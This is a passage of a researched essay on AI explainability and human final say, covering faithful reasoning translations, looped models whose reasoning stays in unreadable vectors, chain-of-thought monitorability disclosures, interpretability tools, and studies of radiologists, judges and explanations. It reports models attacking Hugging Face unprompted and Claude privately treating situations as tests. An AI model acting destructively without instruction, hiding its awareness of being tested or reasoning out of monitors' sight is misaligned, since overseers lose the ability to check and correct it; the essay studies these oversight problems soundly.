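The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily. The comparison may also overstate their method's advantage. They suggest that the single model did so badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. The results are also limited to school mathematics and a small model from 2023.

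Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the original. This is a much weaker standard than correctly stating what produced the output. A solver might reach 42 by a shortcut that happens to work, and the translator might write a proper derivation of 42, which would still count as faithful. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a reader can check the derivation. But a loan applicant who receives a translation of her rejection cannot check it that way, and the reason it gives may be invented.

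### Reasoning that is never written down

All these methods assume that a model writes its reasoning down. In an ordinary language model, each token, roughly a word, becomes a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which passes once through a stack of layers. The model then writes one new token. For a longer calculation, it writes more tokens and reads them back in, so it has to write out much of its work in words that people can read.

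A looped model sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it writes the next word. If the block has ten layers and runs eight times, the model does 80 layers of work per word, and the results of the first seven passes exist only as vectors. A vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers also has room for 64,000 bits of information, while a token from a vocabulary of 130,000 can carry only about 17. Developers therefore have an incentive to let models reason in vectors, but people cannot read that reasoning directly.

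In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used such loops, also known as recurrent depth, in part of Astra. Studies have found that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the report had caused undue alarm, because the company had limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI also denied that Astra's thinking happens in a hidden layer. The company said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional.

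Several of the critics Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They feared that if loops saved money, other companies would copy them and use more of them, until the models' reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that stated reasoning had been one of the few ways to reconstruct what happened in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to.

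Short or missing written reasoning may be a bigger threat to explainability than the design. OpenAI reports that Astra's stated reasoning is a substantially worse guide to its behaviour than that of earlier models, mostly because it is shorter and more often empty. Most of the difference disappeared when the company compared longer reasoning of equal length, although some remained in the tests involving patients' opinions and those involving destructive actions. Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

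Other companies' models are changing in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Google DeepMind has described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. Here greater capability directly reduces explanation, whether or not the model uses loops, because a model that can skip its written steps leaves no working to check, like a person who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head.

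According to Tech Brew, Pachocki has said that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". TechRadar reports that he promised at Astra's launch that OpenAI would stop scaling up its models if monitoring became too unreliable. Without a published threshold, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept that promise.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers disclose five things about each model:

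- **Access and architecture:** qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check the relevant details of the model's design.
- **Naturalness:** how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4.
- **Faithfulness:** results from several tests, since no single test detects every way in which reasoning can mislead.
- **Detection:** what share of harmful behaviour the monitoring misses.
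- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as see the actions.

None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discloses all five items on the list, but each item has been reported by at least one developer, so the list is practical. The item on architecture would have been the most useful in September. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has still not categorically confirmed the looped design, and outsiders can't test what the loops do without knowing about them. They would give only qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning, because competitors could use it to train their own models. They also concede that publicity has a limited effect, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and released the model anyway.

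### Reading a model's internals

If a model doesn't write its reasoning down, researchers can try to read it from the model's internal vectors. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and researchers originally aimed to explain whole networks part by part. Developers mostly still don't understand the mechanisms behind their models' abilities, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

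Researchers can already recover individual concepts from a model's internal computation. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas may answer "Austin" without writing "Texas". A tool called a lens translates the vectors in the model's middle layers into words, and "Texas" may appear among them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*, as a preliminary result, that an improved lens finds such intermediate steps more reliably.

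Another method produces whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Both copies receive a larger reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, so the description has to contain information about the vector.

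Anthropic's researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions showed that Claude sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning it in its output, and other methods supported the finding. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could contain a plausible but false detail, or a phrase that helps the second copy for reasons no reader would guess. The descriptions are therefore best used as leads to check. For example, if a similar tool showed the word "urgent" while an AI read a knee scan, the hospital could remove the scanner's marker, run the AI on the scan again and see whether the finding changed.

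These methods miss most of what happens between the concepts. Finding "Texas" in a vector doesn't show how the model got from Dallas to Texas, or whether it used Texas to get to Austin. Li and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used a model's internal numbers to identify which steps its security analysis contained. A program given only the written analysis could identify them equally well, so the numbers may have reflected text the model had just read rather than the computation behind its answer.

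Two leading teams have now turned away from full explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025, that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", but now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its cause. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative.

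This is a change of priorities, and neither team has shown that full explanation is impossible. But it is a good indication of what a hospital can expect in the next few years. Specialists will be able to answer some narrow questions about a model, such as whether it reacts to a marker, but each answer will take hours or days. Radiologists won't get a faithful explanation of every finding as they work.

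### Teaching people what a model has learned

Even a faithful account may not help if the model relies on something people don't know, as in Robbins's imagined finding based on eye colour. A chess study suggests that people can sometimes learn such things. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in its network that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

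The researchers took positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, then searched its internal numbers for a pattern that separated the two lines. They kept a pattern only if it passed two checks. First, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to improve after training on positions that illustrated the pattern, which showed that it could be learned. Second, the pattern had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, which suggested that it was new to people.

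The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had considered, and afterwards tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The ideas often have no name, and the grandmasters learned them from examples without being given definitions.

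The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero's choices in selected positions, not results in ordinary games. The findings still suggest that people can learn some superhuman knowledge.

The teaching was easier in chess than it would be in medicine. The researchers could produce as many examples as they liked, and AlphaZero's choices were reliable enough to serve as the correct answers. A hospital that wanted to teach radiologists a texture its AI had discovered would need scans of knees that surgeons had later examined, to confirm that the texture indicates a tear. The radiologists would have to take the course before their shift, since the minute they have for each scan is too short to learn to see something new. After the course, they could look for the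 texture themselves instead of relying on the AI's account of it.

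## Whether a human final say keeps the AI's accuracy

Suppose the hospital's AI gets 95% of knee scans right, the radiologist gets 90% right on her own, and 93% of the reports she signs after seeing the AI's findings are right. The AI makes her more accurate, which is augmentation. But her signed reports contain two more errors per hundred than the AI's findings alone, so this isn't synergy, which would require the signed reports to be more accurate than both her own findings and the AI's.

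### The average experiment

Most experiments on people working with AI have roughly this result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured differences in performance (effect sizes) from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They converted each difference to Hedges' *g* so that they could compare tests scored in percentages with tasks timed in minutes. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, with a slight correction for small samples. If scores typically vary by ten points around the average, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

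People with AI outperformed people without it by *g* = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people working alone. But human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone, by *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

The second figure rests on much less evidence, only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pairs, because luck tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores.

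Results varied widely around both averages. I², which estimates how much of the variation comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance, was 92.9% for the gain and 93.8% for the loss. Neither average is therefore much use for predicting what will happen at a particular hospital. Results were better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, and gains over humans alone were larger when the AI gave explanations. These comparisons are exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

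AI agents did nearly all of this meta-analysis. They screened 15,495 records, read the 2,403 papers that looked relevant and extracted the numbers from the 420 that qualified. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent, built on another company's model, checked 30 more. The second agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and it found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes. These checks were small, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Macnamara (2026) discusses a separate test in which eight language models did an estimated 6,500 hours of data extraction in under an hour. Their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on what they were extracting. The two averages therefore deserve more confidence than the comparisons between kinds of experiment, because those comparisons depend on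 how an agent labelled each experiment.

The same pattern appeared before generative AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them with simpler systems. Human-AI pairs did better than humans alone by 0.64 but worse than the better party alone by 0.23. The pair beat the better party by 0.46 when that was the human, and fell short of it by 0.54 when that was the AI.

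One research team found that people using an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another, although the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) were the same. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. At identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, the three-part aim would be harder to achieve where AI is very capable, which is where it matters most.

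### What an override has to achieve

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), makes it possible to work out exactly where the accuracy goes. Each decision gets three digits, which record whether the human's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In a 101 case, the radiologist was right, the AI was wrong and she kept her own answer. In a 010 case, she was wrong, the AI was right and she kept her own answer anyway. The loss or gain compared with the AI then follows in three steps:

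1. The final decision is right in the cases that end in 1, which are 001, 011, 101 and 111.
2. The AI is right in the cases with 1 in the middle, which are 010, 011, 110 and 111.
3. The cases 011 and 111 are in both lists, so they cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other.

final accuracy − AI accuracy = Pr(101) + Pr(001) − Pr(010) − Pr(110)

In the 001 and 110 cases, the human and the AI agreed and the human then switched to a different answer. If she never switches after agreeing with the AI, both terms are zero, and her final accuracy minus the AI's is the share of right overrides minus the share of wrong ones. To beat the AI, more than half of her overrides have to be right. If the AI is more accurate than she is alone, beating it also means beating her own unaided accuracy, so this condition is enough for synergy.

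When the human is more accurate than the AI, the pair has to be more accurate than she is alone, rather than more accurate than the AI. The same subtraction shows that she must then be right more often than wrong when she switches to the AI's answer, that is, Pr(011) > Pr(100).

It can be hard for a radiologist to be right in more than half of her overrides. If she is 90% accurate, the AI is 95% accurate and their errors are independent, she is right in only about a third of their disagreements. If she overrode the AI every time they disagreed, accuracy would fall to her own 90%. She has to pick out the disagreements in which she is right, and a better AI makes that harder. If the AI were 99% accurate, she would be right in only one disagreement out of 12. Even perfect overrides would then add only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for the 95% accurate AI.

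Campagner and colleagues counted these patterns in seven sets of medical decisions. In each, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Final decision | Right overrides (101) | Wrong overrides (010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk, bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
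| Inflammation, capsule videos | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis videos | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In the knee study's 1,548 decisions, radiologists overrode the AI correctly in 202 and wrongly in 238. In another 12, they changed an answer on which they and the AI had agreed, once for the better and 11 times for the worse. Their final accuracy therefore differed from the AI's by (202 + 1 − 238 − 11)/1,548, or about −3 percentage points.

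In the colorectal study of 10,580 decisions, the same sum is (954 + 245 − 251 − 173)/10,580, or about +7 points. The doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, so synergy also required them to beat their own 77%. They did so because, when they deferred to the AI, they were right 827 times and wrong 540 times.

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, and in all three the clinicians were more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four, the AI was stronger and most overrides were wrong. The knee radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of their 507 disagreements with the AI (87%), and clinicians in the other three studies without synergy kept theirs in 68% to 74% of disagreements. These counts, reported by Campagner and colleagues, suggest that the clinicians corrected the AI often but in the wrong cases. Campagner and colleagues instead call the pattern a "dominance trap",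 in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may have been easier or harder to spot than those of a real one. The two studies with real systems, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, both found synergy, although the X-ray study has only 288 decisions. The clinicians also looked at every case twice, which could improve their answers even without an AI. In the colorectal study, 72 of the 775 extra right answers came from doctors changing an answer that the AI had agreed with.

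### Why no simple rule solves this

A hospital might try to avoid bad overrides with a fixed rule, such as following whichever party is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no such rule is safe in general, even when both the human and the AI give calibrated probabilities. If a calibrated radiologist gives each patient in a group a 70% chance of having a tear, 70% of them will have one.

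Their result concerns any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or no. They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *less* accurate party on every possible set of cases. This is a very low standard, yet the only rules that meet it follow the same party in every case except those where the other party is completely certain.

An invented example with 200 scans shows how following the more confident party can fail. In the first 100 scans, ten ligaments are torn:

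- The radiologist gives every scan a 10% chance of a tear. She calls them all intact and is right 90 times.
- The AI gives ten scans a 70% chance, and seven of those are torn. It gives the other 90 about a 3% chance, and three of those are torn. It is right 94 times.
- They disagree on ten scans. She is 90% sure and the AI is only 70% sure, so the rule follows her and is right 90 times.

In the second 100 scans the roles are reversed, so the radiologist is right 94 times and the rule, which now follows the AI, is again right 90 times. Over all 200 scans, the radiologist and the AI are each right 184 times (92%), while the rule is right 180 times (90%). Averaging their probabilities does no better, because the average of 10% and 70% is 40%, which still counts as "intact".

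Both parties were calibrated, so neither was overconfident in the usual sense. The radiologist's 90% is correct across her 100 scans, but she was right on only three of the ten where the AI disagreed with her, and nobody could tell that from either probability. Peng and colleagues prove that every rule that sometimes follows one party and sometimes the other fails in some similar case.

Complete certainty is an exception because a calibrated party that is completely certain is never wrong. One safe arrangement is therefore to let the AI decide and have the radiologist step in only for unmistakable errors, such as a scan of the wrong knee. Peng and colleagues describe two other exceptions. One is when mistakes are independent, which is why a majority vote of jurors can beat any single juror, but a radiologist and an AI that look at the same image are unlikely to make independent mistakes.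 The other is when people collect records of how both did on the same cases and learn from them where each is better.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee of success, so a rule that fails on these 200 scans might still work well on a real hospital's patients. A radiologist also has more to go on than two probabilities. She may know about an old injury or notice that the image is blurred, and such information can help her decide when to overrule the AI.

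### Radiologists and other doctors

Extra information helps radiologists, but they often use the AI badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The experiment varied whether they saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

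The AI had only the X-ray and was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average, because gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when it was unsure. By contrast, giving them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

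Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Ideal reasoning would give a weight of 1 both to one's own evidence and to what the AI adds, but the radiologists gave their own evidence about 0.88 and the AI's about 0.26. This mistake alone would only waste some of the AI's help, because their judgments would still move in the right direction.

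The second mistake, which can make the AI's help harmful, was that radiologists treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and thinks there is a 30% chance of disease. The AI reports 40% based on the same shadow. This gives her little new information, but she counts the shadow twice and raises her estimate. In the data, radiologists made this kind of shift when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%.

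Given these habits, the best policy was to leave most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see its answer. The experiment was limited because radiologists worked on old cases with no patient waiting, though they were about as accurate as the doctors who had first read the same X-rays. The AI was also a 2019 design, and radiologists might respond differently to a newer one.

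Doctors also accept wrong suggestions from AI. Margondai and colleagues describe a mammography study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced this automation bias but did not eliminate it. A person with the final say can therefore lose accuracy in two ways, by rejecting right answers and by accepting wrong ones that she would have avoided on her own.

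Doctors assisted by a language model can perform much worse than the model does alone. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues also summarize, doctors worked through written diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But the written cases included all the relevant facts, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to find them by questioning and examining the patient. The 16-point gap therefore probably overstates what patients would gain if the model worked alone.

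Relying on AI may also erode the skill people need to override it well. In one study, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterward. Critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study followed only 19 doctors. If the effect is real, doctors who have the final say over a strong AI could become less and less able to correct it.

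### Judges who override a risk score

The clearest measurement of how much accuracy is lost to human discretion in real decisions comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and prior arrests, then recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

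A fair comparison has to account for how lenient each judge is, because a judge who jails everyone will see no misconduct. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss a court date or are arrested again. The algorithm could instead have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If fewer than 13 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's choices led to more misconduct without freeing more people.

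Some people in the algorithm's group stayed in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the court assigned judges almost at random within each shift. Lenient judges released many defendants of the kind that stricter judges detained, and those defendants' records show how such people behave after release.

At the same release rate, judges' overrides raised misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

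The other 10% of judges in this court beat the algorithm, so a human final say can improve on one. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, in similar cases. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges also overreacted by detaining more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

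Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. They returned to their old habits soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Public pressure affected how often the judges overrode the algorithm but didn't help them choose better cases to override.

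A recommendation can also change the consequences a judge expects from a decision. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's results are consistent with this explanation. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes badly. If so, some decisions that look like agreement with the algorithm are self-protection, which is a poor sign that the judge is exercising effective control.

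### Whether the price is worth paying

Defenders of a human final say can reply that accuracy isn't its only purpose. A defendant may want a person to answer for the decision to jail him, and many choices involve values that no accuracy score measures. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept part of this point, noting that law, ethics or safety sometimes rules out full automation. In those cases, the relevant comparison is between a human using AI and a human working alone, and AI usually helps. But that comparison assumes full automation is already banned. Anyone deciding whether to ban it also needs to know how much accuracy a ban would lose.

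In the four medical studies where the AI was stronger, giving humans the final say lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.6 percentage points, or roughly 5 to 56 more wrong decisions per 1,000. In the bail study, it raised misconduct by 2.4 points. Where the clinicians were stronger, the final decisions were 4 to 10 points more accurate than the AI's. Most of the losses are small enough that a good reason for human control could outweigh them, but too large for a busy hospital to ignore.

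Whether people get anything in return for lost accuracy depends on why the human overrides the algorithm. If the algorithm recommends detaining a man but a judge releases him because he has just started drug treatment, she can explain that reason to him and to the public, even if she turns out to be wrong. An override that is no better than a coin flip gives the defendant neither an accurate decision nor a good reason. The value of having someone answerable is therefore a reason to allow overrides that the person can justify, but it is not a reason to override often.

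Human responsibility doesn't require frequent overrides, since a radiologist can also answer for relying on a well-tested AI. If she overrides it only when she has strong evidence, her decisions could be as accurate as the AI's or more accurate. But it is hard to stay alert enough to notice that evidence after weeks in which the AI has been right.

The claim that human decisions serve other values also needs checking case by case. It is weak for bail in this city, because the law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they weighted different kinds of misconduct by their harm to society. The claim is stronger for decisions such as how to treat a dying patient, where the patient's wishes help determine which answer is right. The medical counts also weight all errors equally, so a radiologist who prevents one disastrous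 operation but makes three harmless mistakes is counted as having made the results worse.

As AI gets more accurate, giving humans the final say will probably reduce accuracy by more, unless people change how they use the AI. Suppose the 90% accurate radiologist keeps her own answer in a random half of her disagreements with the AI. If their errors are independent, her final accuracy is 2.5 percentage points below the AI's when the AI is right 95% of the time, and 4.5 points below when it is right 99% of the time.

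## Whether explanations help people decide

A radiologist can beat a more accurate AI if she overrides it in the right cases, and explanations are supposed to help her tell which cases those are. Researchers test this by measuring how often people accept the AI's right answers and its wrong ones. An explanation that raises both rates equally has only made people more trusting. To improve their judgement, it has to widen the gap between the two rates.

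Overall accuracy can rise even when explanations only persuade people to agree with the AI. If persuasive explanations get the 90% accurate radiologist to accept every finding from the 95% accurate AI, her accuracy rises to 95%, although she has stopped judging the scans. The October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found an exploratory but statistically clear link between explanations and larger gains over humans alone (*p* = 0.002). That link may partly reflect greater agreement, because gains were also larger when the AI was stronger than the human (*p* = 0.007), and people can gain from a strong AI simply by agreeing with it more. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link between explanations and synergy.

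### The experiments that changed the field's mind

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all the early studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI was much better than the people, so people would have done even better by always accepting its answer. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Two tasks were to decide whether a beer or book review was mostly positive, and the third was to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short argument written by a person for the logic questions.

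On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw its answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights as an explanation reached 88%. On the other tasks too, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but explanations added no detectable benefit. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

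Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI's uncertain answers less often, but they still had to find the right answer, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

If people accept explanations without thinking, making them think first might help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In a quarter of the meals, a simulated AI overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or make their own choice first. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

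| Help | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| AI and explanation after a click, a wait or a first choice | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its explanation from the start accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time. The extra step cut this to 48%, but people who took it still did far worse than people with no AI. It also made people reject more of the AI's right answers, so overall accuracy barely changed. People liked the more effective designs less, and the benefit was greatest for those who enjoy hard thinking. A hospital that makes radiologists record their own reading before seeing the AI's can therefore expect them to accept fewer of the AI's errors, but its reports may not be more accurate overall.

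In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suspected that many people reasonably choose not to check an AI's explanation when checking takes as much effort as doing the task. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also drew its path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

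The drawn path reduced acceptance of wrong answers on large mazes, which were slow to solve by hand, but not on small or medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

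Automation bias therefore varies with effort and reward. But these explanations were unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with a visible error, whereas a real AI can give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks sound.

### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, turned this idea into a general argument about when explanations improve decisions:

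1. To do better than both the AI and herself alone, a person has to know when to accept the AI's answer.
2. An explanation helps her with this only if it lets her verify the answer.
3. Verifying is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than solving the problem herself.
4. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't let her verify it.
5. Most explanations therefore won't improve her decisions.

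Fok and Weld checked the argument against 29 tasks from published experiments. In five tasks, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed synergy. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three tasks people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The fit is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public when they did.

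The second premise is the most disputed. An explanation might show that an AI used bad reasoning without letting anyone verify its answer, for example by highlighting a mark outside the lung on a lung scan. Fok and Weld accept that this happens but think it is rare, because an AI often has a credible reason for a wrong answer. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, so if it reported a torn ligament because of the scanner's "urgent" marker, the ligament may still be torn, and the radiologist has to read the scan from the beginning.

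The argument also implies that an inaccurate AI can be useful if its answers are easy to verify. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

A maze is the ideal case for checking an answer, since finding a path may take minutes and following a drawn one takes seconds. Even here, the check can show that the maze has a way out but not that it has none, because a path that crosses a wall rules out only that path.

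When an AI highlights a tear on a knee scan, it saves the radiologist some searching, but she still needs the same skill to judge the tear. If the AI reports that the knee is normal, highlighting part of the scan can't show that there is no tear elsewhere. She has to check the whole knee, so the explanation saves her almost no work in the cases where the AI may have missed a tear.

Suppose an AI writes a 40-page memo that cites 60 court rulings and concludes that a client will win. At three minutes per citation, a lawyer can check them all against the rulings in three hours, far less time than the research would have taken her. But even if every citation is correct, the memo may have left out a ruling that would lose the case, or weighed the rulings badly. To find out, she has to redo much of the research.

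How the lawyer checks the citations matters too. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers against a document. People shown the relevant passages worked faster than people given the whole document and reached similar quality. People shown a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they trusted the AI too much and became less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this worse, which is a concern for a 40-page memo. The lawyer would do better to read the relevant passages than to rely on an AI's explanation of whether they support the memo.

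### Fluent explanations

Language models' answers nearly always include an explanation, usually in confident prose. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources or both.

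| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

People accepted wrong answers so often because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Links increased acceptance of right answers by 6 points and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by 10, although people opened them only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the reduction for wrong answers.

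Contradictions in an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. A model that contradicts itself less often will give people fewer of these clues when it is wrong.

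A more recent experiment used problems that people couldn't solve themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. When people saw only the answer, they accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones (calculated from the published accuracy figures). With a one-sided explanation, these rates rose to 75% and 58%. With arguments both for and against the answer, they were 68% and 47%.

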